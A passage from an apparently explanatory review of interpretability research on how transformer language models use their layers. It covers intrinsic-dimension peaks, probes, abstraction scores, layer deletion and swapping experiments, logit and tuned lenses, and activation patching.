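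At very short distances, noise can hide the true dimension, much as a thick wire looks three-dimensional from close up. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) therefore extended the method to more distant neighbors in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their estimator, GRIDE, can compare the distances to the second and fourth neighbors, for instance, or to the 32nd and 64th. Researchers try several ranges and look for one in which the estimate stays stable.

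### A mid-depth peak in five language models

Cheng and colleagues applied GRIDE to every layer of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, using versions with 32 layers and about 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 20-token passages from three text collections, represented each passage by its last token's vector, and analyzed 10,000 passages at a time. The estimated dimensions were on the order of ten, compared with the 4,096 numbers in each vector.

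In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT.

The peak depended on both training and coherent text. An untrained Pythia had no peak, and one emerged as training progressed. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages, the dimension stayed low at every layer, even though random word sequences vary more than real sentences do. This may be because the model adds little about the earlier words to the last token's vector when those words don't help it predict the next token.

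To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared each passage's neighbors at different layers. Their measure, information imbalance, takes the nearest neighbor of each passage in one space, A, and looks up how near that neighbor is in another space, B:

Δ(A → B) = (2 / N²) Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rank in B of passage i's nearest neighbor from A, where 1 means the nearest. With 10,000 passages and an average rank of 500, Δ is 2 × 500 / 10,000 = 0.1. A value near 0 means that neighbors in A are also neighbors in B, and one near 1 means that A gives no information about neighbors in B. Δ from A to B can differ from Δ from B to A. For example, cities that are close on a map have similar latitudes, but a similar latitude doesn't make them close, since they can be on different continents.

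Neighbors at the dimension peak gave little information about neighbors in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of abstraction, but it could also be a sign of context dependence. Near the input, the last token's vector mostly reflects that token, so passages that end in the same word are neighbors. Once the vector also reflects the other 19 tokens, its neighbors will change even if the added information isn't abstract. Neighbors at one model's peak did predict neighbors at another's well, so whatever information the peak layers add is similar across models.

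Probes provide better evidence of abstraction. Their accuracy in identifying a sentence's length and the words it contained fell through the peak in dimension. Accuracy reached or came close to its maximum within the peak on three less superficial tasks: detecting scrambled word order, a word that made no sense in its sentence, and two events in an implausible order. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also leveled off there. In most cases, accuracy then stayed high while the dimension fell. The peak therefore marks where this information first becomes fully readable, and later layers can keep it at a lower dimension. Information about specific words partly returned after the peak, as expected if the model goes from words to meaning and back to words.

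Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict the next token better. Cheng and colleagues compared the depth at which the peak began with surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the actual next token a lower probability, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). Higher peaks were also associated with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker and not significant (−0.46, p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that a model that finishes analyzing the input earlier has more layers left to refine its prediction. But the 15 combinations of model and text collection they compared include only five models, and three of the 15 come from OPT, whose peak is much later than the other models' peaks. Other differences between the models could explain much of the correlation.

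### Two studies that find abstraction at low dimension

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, also found an early peak in dimension, but they found the clearest semantic information in the low-dimensional layers after it. Their main results come from ESM-2, a family of models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids, and iGPT, which generates images one piece at a time.

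In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32, depending on model size, and then fell to between 5 and 7. In the image models, it fell from a similar peak to about 22, roughly 40% of the way through the layers. To test for semantic information, the researchers checked how many of each item's nearest neighbors shared its label. For images, the label was the kind of object shown, and for proteins it was a superfamily, a group of distant evolutionary relatives. Neighbors shared a label most often where the dimension was low. During training, the peak formed first and the low-dimensional region developed later.

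*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Shen, Dong and Xiong, reports a similar link in language models. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 50 grade-school math problems and recorded the latest token's vector at up to 30 steps per answer. The estimated dimension of these vectors dipped in the middle layers.

In a separate test, the researchers used word sequences with the same pattern but different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained on one vocabulary was best at recognizing the patterns in the other when it used the middle layers, where it was harder to tell which word the model had just read. This is good evidence of abstraction because the vocabularies had no words in common. The test doesn't show that the abstract patterns were low-dimensional, because the researchers measured dimension only on the math answers. The probe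 also used only what each layer added to the residual stream, while the dimension estimate used the whole stream.

### Whether differences in method explain the conflict

| Study | What each point represents | Vector | Neighbors used to estimate dimension | Test of abstraction | Dimension where abstraction appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A separate passage | Last token | One neighbor and another twice as far down the ranking | Trained probes | High |
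| Valeriani and colleagues | A separate protein or image | Average of all tokens | First and second | Labels of nearest neighbors | Low |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | One step in an answer | Latest token | First 20 | Probes tested on new words | Low |

The estimator is unlikely to be the cause. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) applied six versions of GRIDE, including one equivalent to TwoNN, to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Pythia. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers with all six. Cheng et al. and Valeriani et al. also agree on the early peak and disagree only about where semantic information appears.

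The choice of token probably explains only part of the conflict. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports that informal tests with last-token vectors gave a weaker signal than tests that combined several tokens, but similar patterns across layers. However, those tests compared the meaning and grammar of sentences and did not measure dimension.

The data matter more for the math results. Up to 30 points came from the same answer, so a point's 20 nearest neighbors could easily include many steps from its own answer. The estimate may then reflect how much the vectors vary within one answer, while Cheng and colleagues measured how much they vary between unrelated passages. Suppose a layer gave every token in a text the same vector, representing the text's topic. The vectors within each text would not vary, but those from 10,000 texts could still vary in many directions.

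Pythia models show both patterns. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the tokens of a single text spread across different directions, using the entropy of the eigenvalues:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If all of it lies along one direction, S is 0, and if it is split equally between two, S is ln 2. In Pythia, this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and it dropped further in larger versions. Cheng and colleagues compared separate passages in the same family of models and found a peak in the middle layers. Tokens within a text can therefore become more alike while different texts become more varied.

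The dip in entropy may exaggerate how alike the tokens become, because decoders often develop extremely large vectors at the first token. If one vector is 100 units long and 19 others are 1 unit long, the first accounts for 99.8% of the total squared length. The entropy would then be close to zero even if the other 19 vectors all pointed in different directions.

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) also found that the dimension depends on which variation researchers measure. The paths that vectors follow during reasoning had an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size, while the global dimension varied widely.

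Apart from the difference between text and proteins or images, the conflict with Valeriani and colleagues may come mostly from differences in how abstraction is tested. Suppose that sentiment is one of 30 directions in which texts vary equally. A trained probe can use that direction and ignore the other 29, but distance depends on all 30, so a text's nearest neighbors will often have a different sentiment. If a later layer shrinks the variation along the other 29 directions, neighbors will mostly share a sentiment, and the estimated dimension will fall.

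A trained probe therefore tests whether a layer has kept the shared meaning, while the neighbor test also depends on whether the layer has reduced other differences, and abstraction involves both. The meaning could become readable during the peak but dominate the distances only after it, which would fit both sets of results. Cheng and colleagues also name the neighbor test and the averaging of tokens as possible reasons for the disagreement. Applying both tests to the same texts at every layer would be a direct check.

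### What a dimension estimate measures

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates don't track the true dimension of the vectors. A typical network layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and no function with this limit can increase the dimension of a set of points. It can't turn a line into a sheet, for example. By this argument, the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, so the early rise in the estimates must be an artifact.

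The argument applies to the vectors at all token positions together, but most studies of language models use only the last position. Attention can bring variation from other positions into the last one. If a set of passages all end in "the", the last token's embedding is the same in every passage, but a few layers later its vector differs between passages. The dimension at that position can therefore rise even if the dimension of the whole sequence can't.

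Schulte and Rügamer's second argument also applies to the last token. A model can receive only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. This is correct, but it concerns dimension at infinitely small distances. The estimates describe how texts are arranged at the distances between actual neighbors, which can still be informative.

In their experiments, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers because near and far neighbours move away from a point by similar amounts. If the first two neighbours move from distances of 1 and 1.2 to 3 and 3.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.07, and the dimension estimated from that one ratio rises from about 5 to 15. Doubling both distances would not change the estimate.

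The estimated dimension also closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues across texts, so the safest interpretation of the peak is that texts differ along many directions at once. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the vectors move apart because the model adds each text's specific context to its last token. If so, the early rise is evidence of context dependence at least as much as of abstraction.

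### Sentences matched in grammar or meaning

Matched sentences allow a more direct test, because researchers choose in advance what the sentences share. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni used about 2,000 short English sentences and tested mainly DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. For syntax, they matched sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they used paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

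The similarity score is 1 minus the average information imbalance in the two directions. It is high if sentences that are close to each other have paraphrases that are also close to each other, and 0 if the two sets of neighbors are unrelated.

For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not clearly drop until the last layer. If the model returns from meaning to words, it does so very late. For sentences with matching grammar, similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens in order. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards much of the information about token order, lowered the similarity, but it stayed above 0.4.

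The high score for grammar in the early layers may not require much context. Most words have one usual part of speech, so six word vectors in order already contain much of the pattern. Recognizing that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing usually requires combining words. The later rise in the score for meaning could therefore come from more abstraction, more use of context, or both.

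The researchers then tried to isolate each kind of information by averaging. A sentence's syntactic centroid is the average vector of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Their meanings differ, so the average should mostly keep the grammar. Its semantic centroid is the average vector of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. To remove a centroid C from a sentence vector X, the researchers subtracted the part of X that points in the same direction:

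X − (X · C / |C|²) C

For example, removing the component of X = (3, 4) along C = (2, 0) leaves (0, 4). The control experiment removed centroids from other sentences or patterns, since removing almost any average could take away a direction that all the vectors share.

Removing the semantic centroid greatly reduced paraphrase similarity, mainly in the middle layers, but had little effect on grammatical similarity. Removing the syntactic centroid reduced grammatical similarity and also noticeably reduced paraphrase similarity, though less than removing the semantic centroid did. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni suggest that meaning depends partly on grammar, for instance on which noun comes before the verb, while a grammatical pattern can remain when its meaning is removed.

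A second test casts some doubt on this asymmetry. The researchers trained a probe to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and also checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosine similarity. The table gives the best result from any layer:

| Centroid removed | Grammar pattern identified (%) | Paraphrase in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
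| Semantic | 85 | 66 |
| Syntactic | 10 | 90 |
| Semantic, from another sentence | 85 | 83 |
| Syntactic, from another pattern | 81 | 85 |

Here, removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases slightly easier to find. One likely reason is that paraphrases often differ in grammar, so removing grammatical information makes them more alike. But removing it lowered the neighbor-based score, which compares relationships among the original sentences with those among their paraphrases. Whether meaning appears to depend on the syntactic centroid therefore varies with the test.

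In both tests, simple averages contained a substantial part of the grammar and meaning. Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The syntactic part was larger in the early layers, and the semantic part was larger in the central ones. All the sentences had ten words or fewer, so these results provide little evidence about how layers combine information across longer texts.

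### Better features from the middle layers

If the central layers represent meaning most clearly, their vectors should also be more useful for comparing texts. Skean and colleagues tested this with vectors from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the state-space model Mamba. The 32 tasks involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones or ranking them by relevance. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

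With dozens of layers to choose from, at least one will often beat the last layer by chance, so the result for each task is weaker evidence than it seems. But chance would not explain gains as large as 16%, or why the best layers cluster near the middle. A layer could also do well for reasons other than abstraction, such as representing the topic of the whole text, which requires context, or having distances that happen to suit the scoring method.

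The last layer may do worse because a model's final layers specialize in producing the next item and lose some of the information that is useful for other tasks. Results from image models fit this explanation. In four vision transformers that were not trained to predict the next patch of an image, classification accuracy kept rising toward the final layers. In AIM, which was trained that way, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and entropy dipped there, as in Pythia. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training task matters more than whether the input is text or images.

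### Concepts as directions that generalize

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham turn the neuroscientists' definition of abstraction, a direction that stays the same across contexts, into a score. Subtracting the average vector of red circles from that of red squares gives the direction for shape among red objects, u(red). Doing the same for blue objects gives u(blue). The abstraction score is the cosine between them:

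α = cos(u(red), u(blue))

If u(red) is (2, 1) and u(blue) is (2, −1), the shared part is 2 and the part that depends on color is 1 or −1. The score is then (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that color does not change the direction of shape. The higher the score, the better a probe trained to recognize shape in red objects should work on blue ones.

The researchers solved the equations for how this score changes during training in a simplified network. It has no attention and no nonlinear steps such as ReLU, and the solution assumes that training strengthens each component of the data equally at every layer. For a network with L hidden layers, the score at layer ℓ follows this rule:

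arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/L) arctanh α(L)

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1, and on this stretched scale abstraction changes by the same amount at every layer. At the end of training, the score at the last hidden layer depends on the inputs and on the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce:

arctanh α(L) = [arctanh α(input) + L arctanh α(target)] / (L + 1)

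Suppose the score is 0.2 for the inputs and 0.8 for the targets. In a network with four hidden layers, the layers score about 0.36, 0.51, 0.63 and 0.73. With nine hidden layers, the last one reaches about 0.77. Abstraction increases with depth here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, the same equations would give scores that decrease with depth.

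That condition makes it unclear what the theory predicts for language models, whose inputs and targets are both tokens. The tests of depth used images. In small networks trained to recognize shapes and colors, the final score was higher in deeper networks, and the score rose from layer to layer within an eight-block network. The score for shape also rose with depth in DINOv3, a large vision transformer.

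The paper's language experiment tests a different prediction, that nonlinear steps weaken abstraction. Yang, Saxe and Latham used 80 word pairs for each of 18 translation directions in a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model. For English and Spanish, they subtracted the vector for "hombre" from the one for "man", did the same for the other pairs, and calculated the average cosine between the differences. They measured this only at the final layer, before and after removing the nonlinearity from its feed-forward step.

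The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and scores increased for all 18 translation directions. The average accuracy of probes trained on half of the word pairs and tested on the other half rose slightly, from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The probes can be accurate despite the low cosines because they combine many examples. If the differences all had the same length, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one, compared with 0.207 for a single difference.

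Extending this experiment to every layer could show whether abstraction increases with depth in a language model, which the current version doesn't show. If the differences between translations became more parallel at deeper layers, abstraction would be increasing without any influence from surrounding words, because the model receives each word by itself.

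## Removing, skipping and reordering layers

Probes and geometric measures describe the vectors at each layer but can't show whether later layers depend on those vectors. Researchers can test this by deleting a layer, or swapping two, and checking how much the model's predictions change. If each layer builds on the output of the one before, the predictions should get much worse.

### Why a model still runs with a layer missing

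If A(h) is what layer A adds to the residual stream when it receives the vector h, the next layer receives:

h + A(h)

Without layer A, the next layer receives h, which still contains everything the earlier layers added. The model therefore keeps producing predictions, though they may be worse.

Swapping A with the next layer, B, keeps both layers but changes what each one receives:

A first: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

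B first: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

Swapping two neighboring layers, A and B, doesn't change the result if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds to the residual stream. Suppose the stream holds two numbers and starts at (1, 0), A adds (0, 1), and B adds (3, 0). Either order gives (4, 1). Now suppose B adds (3, 0) only when the second number is above zero. Running A first still gives (4, 1), but running B first gives (1, 1), because the second number is still zero when B runs. In a strict hierarchy, swapping most pairs of neighboring layers should change the result in this way.

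### How much models lose

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each neighboring pair, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They did not retrain the altered models. Using a million tokens of varied text, they checked how often the top prediction stayed the same, and also compared all the probabilities using the KL divergence:

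KL = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the intact model's probability for token w, and q(w) is the altered model's. The divergence is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical, and about 0.19 if the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the altered model gives each 0.5.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did the least harm, and swapping two of these layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

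The middle layers do contribute, since a single change there removed up to 28% of the accuracy. But in a strict hierarchy, a missing step anywhere would make the model collapse, and the models collapsed only when the change was at one end of the stack.

Lad and colleagues also compared what each layer adds before and after it is swapped, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B. Most attention and feed-forward steps added similar vectors in both positions. But in part of the first half, when a feed-forward step moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the step it displaced than to its own usual output, so neighboring steps there seem to have overlapping functions. In the second half, feed-forward outputs had little in common with their neighbors', which suggests more specialized functions.

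Swapping two layers can be harmless even when they do different things. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, therefore compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's, so that one runs twice and the other not at all. In every model tested, copying changed the predictions at least as much as swapping did, and the difference grew as Pythia models trained. A trained model can thus have layers that can be swapped harmlessly even though neither can replace the other, which looks more like parallel work than a sequence of dependent steps.

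GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, which form 276 possible pairs. Copying gave a divergence below 0.1 for 98 of these pairs, and nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs were within layers 4 to 8, counting from 0. The pair formed by the first two layers had a divergence of 2.60.

Garcia also found that layers with similar representations are not necessarily redundant. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 was the best one to remove according to a common measure of similarity between layers, but removing it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, the best choice according to the swap test, raised it by only 2.5%.

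### Reading a prediction from an unfinished layer

A model normally turns only the last layer's vector into word probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same output step to an earlier layer:

logit lens = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Here h is the vector after the chosen layer, Norm is the model's final normalization, and W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

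Early layers may represent information along directions that W can't read. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b, which researchers train separately for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W · Norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. As with a probe, the model's own weights stay frozen. The tuned lens also shares a weakness with probes, since the correction may compute some of what later layers would otherwise compute.

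The tuned lens and the logit lens can give opposite results for the same layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied both to models predicting the next token of Wikipedia passages. With the tuned lens, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third at the last. With the logit lens, most predictions in the early layers were rare tokens.

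Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens more in early layers and describe the common tokens as statistical guesses that later layers refine. About 80% of the first layer's guesses differed from the final output.

However, the guesses might come from the lens rather than the model. If a layer contained no information about the next token, the best correction would always output the average of the model's final probabilities, which would be highest for common tokens. To test for training bias, Gupta and colleagues reduced the influence of "the" on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. This makes a simple bias toward frequent training examples less likely, but the early layers could still be either promoting common words or carrying little information about the next word.

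### The evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues used their deletion results and measurements from 16 models in five families to propose the four-stage account outlined at the start. They present it as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries between the stages are approximate and that stages can overlap within one layer.

In detokenization, early layers join word fragments and other nearby tokens into units. Attention to the preceding few tokens was strongest in the early layers of these models. In Pythia-2.8B, one early attention head linked the last piece of a four-token word to its first piece, but did not do so for four tokens that didn't form a word. Csordás and colleagues point out that attention to nearby tokens may decline in later layers because the model attends to more distant text, or simply because it spreads its attention over more tokens.

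The damage from removing the first layer is weaker evidence for detokenization. Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. But the tests of context use showed that several first-layer heads in GPT-2 gather information from about 50 earlier tokens.

In the next stage, feature engineering, the model builds up representations of meaning. To test for this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy peaked around the middle layers, but in the five models plotted together it never rose far above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens still gave widely spread probabilities at these depths, so the next-word prediction did not yet seem settled.

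Those probabilities become more concentrated from about the midpoint, in the stage called prediction ensembling. The feed-forward steps in this stage also contain more "prediction neurons", units that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens. Researchers identify them by multiplying a unit's output weights by W, which gives the unit's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary. The term "ensembling" reflects the idea that many such units contribute to the same prediction, so the model can lose some of them without much harm.

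The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the model removes unlikely tokens. In the final few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward steps add larger vectors. Lad and colleagues also took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice. Doing this in the second half of the model made the final probabilities more concentrated, and repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the depth improved benchmark scores.

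The very last layers can have the opposite effect. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to models completing short stories about family relationships. The probabilities became more concentrated in the later layers, then spread out again just before the output, which the researchers suggest may correct overconfidence. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached 50% at some intermediate layers but was 10% at the output, where the top prediction was often a blank to fill in. This drop may be partly because the prompts lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

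### Later layers that hardly affect each other

A model's predictions might survive a deletion even if the later layers now compute something quite different. Csordás and colleagues tested the dependence between layers directly by skipping one layer and measuring how much the output of each later layer changed:

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is the vector that the later layer normally adds to the stream, and c′ is what it adds after the skip. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. The researchers recorded the largest change at any token in any problem, so even a rare dependence would count.

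Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what the layers after it computed. Skipping one in the second half changed the layers after it much less, but affected the final predictions about as much. The layers in the second half are therefore important for the output but mostly don't depend on each other.

In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The information that later tokens use from earlier ones seems to come almost entirely from the first half.

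Midway through the model, each layer's total contribution drops relative to the residual stream, as attention's contribution does. We would expect some decline because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the stream's length would be 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so a new contribution would fall from a quarter of the stream's length to an eighth. But that decline would be gradual, and the drop in Llama was sudden.

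The direction of the contributions changed at the same depth. After the earliest layers, the remaining layers in the first half tended to add vectors that pointed against the residual stream, partly erasing its contents. Layers in the second half tended to add vectors that pointed the same way as the stream and strengthened it. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final predictions at this depth.

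This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that, at every depth, each layer builds a higher abstraction from the one below. A layer can't be building on its predecessor's output if removing that output hardly changes what the layer adds. Abstractions could still build on one another in the first half, where the dependence is strong. A late layer could also add an abstraction of its own, but would have to derive it from information that was mostly in the residual stream by the midpoint. Context dependence need not fall in the second half, because late layers can keep using context that attention collected earlier.

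The change doesn't always come at exactly half depth, and its position depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for it in Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. These are their results for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on everyday commonsense questions:

| Sign of the change | Layer | Share of total depth |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions start to strengthen the stream | 43 | 69% |
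| KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum | 60 | 95% |
| Overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five exceeds 30% | 61 | 97% |

The cosine measure placed the change at a similar fraction of the depth in most of the models, whatever their size, so larger models had more layers both before and after it. The logit-lens measures were less stable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence criterion placed the change at layer 1 for grade-school math and at layer 24 for competition math.

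The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested 26 of them from seven families and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation, while the others mainly made small refinements.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

As noted earlier, Csordás and colleagues found that harder problems did not depend more on the deepest layers, which suggests that those layers don't handle the most demanding reasoning. They used a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Hu and colleagues also found little difference in how much depth models used for commonsense questions, grade-school math and competition math. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their depth either, so their better results probably come from producing more intermediate text.

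These studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and many of those tokens may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard. Curth and colleagues avoided this by using stories that end in a one-word answer. For example, a story says that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories chained together two to ten relationships and contained no irrelevant facts.

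In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and they were poor at the task. Replacing activations, the method described in the next section, suggested that longer chains also made models start combining information in earlier layers. Models trained further on the task adapted their depth to chain length more clearly.

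A long story and a short one can have the same answer, such as "daughter", which is equally abstract in both. The model therefore needs the extra layers to combine more facts from more text, not to produce a more abstract answer. Similarly, for subjects and objects in BERT, depth followed the use of context more closely than the level of abstraction.

The transformer design allows models to use their depth this way. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on math problems did use deeper layers for later steps. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves that, within one subclass of transformers, deeper models can carry out computations that shallower ones can't. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers can track a changing state over a long input if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

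*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models made better use of their depth when researchers started with fewer layers and gradually inserted more in the middle of the network during training. Training all the layers together from the start may therefore be partly why the second half of current models contributes less.

### From meaning back to particular words

Late layers have to turn what the model has computed into one particular token. With both lenses, the kind of answer seems to become readable before the exact word does. In the family stories, the logit lens gave words for relatives a very high total probability from about two-thirds of the way through every model, including small models that usually predicted the wrong relative.

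Gupta and colleagues found a similar order in multiple-choice tests. In Pythia-6.9B, the letters A, B, C and D rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking within the first half of the model, and the later layers chose among them. In Llama 3 8B, the middle layers sometimes ranked a lowercase version of one of the letters near the top. When the model had to label a review "positive" or "negative", these layers also ranked "neutral" highly, although it wasn't an option. They seem to represent the kind of answer needed before the model selects the permitted wording.

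That fits the account in which a model goes from words to meaning and back. It also fits the partial return of information about specific words after dimension peaks at mid-depth. However, the Llama examples come from a few prompts and don't show how often the middle layers produce a related but incorrect word.

How early a word becomes readable also depends on how predictable it is. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

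Some of this gap is probably an artifact. A lens that predicts "the" for nearly every early vector will be correct from the first layer whenever the model's final choice is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each word entered the top rank and found the same pattern, but this check doesn't remove the problem, because a correct default guess never has to change.

Facts that take several tokens to state provide better evidence. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is no less abstract than "New", but it is much easier to predict after "New York". The late layers therefore contribute most when the next token is hardest to predict, whether or not it is abstract.

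### How far robustness counts against a hierarchy

Swapping neighboring layers can rule out a hierarchy in which every layer needs the one before it, but a model with a coarser hierarchy could still work after most swaps. Suppose a 48-layer model worked in four steps of 12 layers each, with the layers in each step working in parallel. Only three of the 47 neighboring pairs would cross a boundary between steps, so the other 44 swaps could be harmless even if the order of the steps were essential. Lad and colleagues found blocks of layers with similar representations, which fits this arrangement.

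Redundancy could also hide a dependence. If layers 10 and 11 both compute that "Paris" is a city, layer 12 loses that information only if both are deleted. Later layers can also partly compensate for a missing one, an effect researchers call self-repair. Deleting layers one at a time therefore tends to underestimate how much the model relies on what they compute.

Deleting a layer can also exaggerate its importance. Later layers then receive vectors unlike those they processed in training, and some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than the loss of particular information. The mismatch probably explains much of the harm from removing the first layer, which converts embeddings into the form the rest of the model uses.

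Csordás and colleagues reduced this problem in another experiment by replacing the stream at one token with the average vector for that layer. An average vector has a more typical length and direction than a stream with a layer missing, although it may still be unlike any vector the model normally produces. On a basic arithmetic problem, the replacement changed the answer's probabilities in the first half of Llama 3.1 8B but had little effect in the second half. This agrees with the layer-skipping results, so unusual vectors are less likely to explain the weak effects in the second half.

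The choice of task also matters, because much of ordinary text is easy to predict, and a model can keep most of its top predictions while losing the ability to reason in several steps. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies found models robust to skipped and reordered layers on most tasks, but not on math. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, describes an experiment that removed half the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model with little loss of performance, but it lists complex multi-step math as an open question. The model in that experiment was also fine-tuned somewhat after the removal, which may have allowed the remaining layers to compensate for the missing ones.

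## Replacing activations to test whether abstract representations are used

Activation patching can show which information a model uses, whereas deleting a layer shows only that the model uses something from it. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in a chosen way, copy activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if those activations carried the information that differs.

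### Information that doesn't reach the output

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models handle grammar better when a probe can recover more of a sentence's grammatical structure from their activations. The researchers trained syntax probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main probe learned a linear transformation that made the squared distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe's score was the share of true links it recovered. For each model, the researchers used the layer with the highest score, which was usually in the first half of the model.

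They compared these scores with results on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Across the 32 models, the main probe's scores explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP results, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). When 13 grammatical phenomena were considered separately, the syntax probes predicted performance only for the agreement of words such as "herself". A control probe that measured only similarity in word meaning predicted performance on irregular word forms, so a single correlation like this may be a coincidence.

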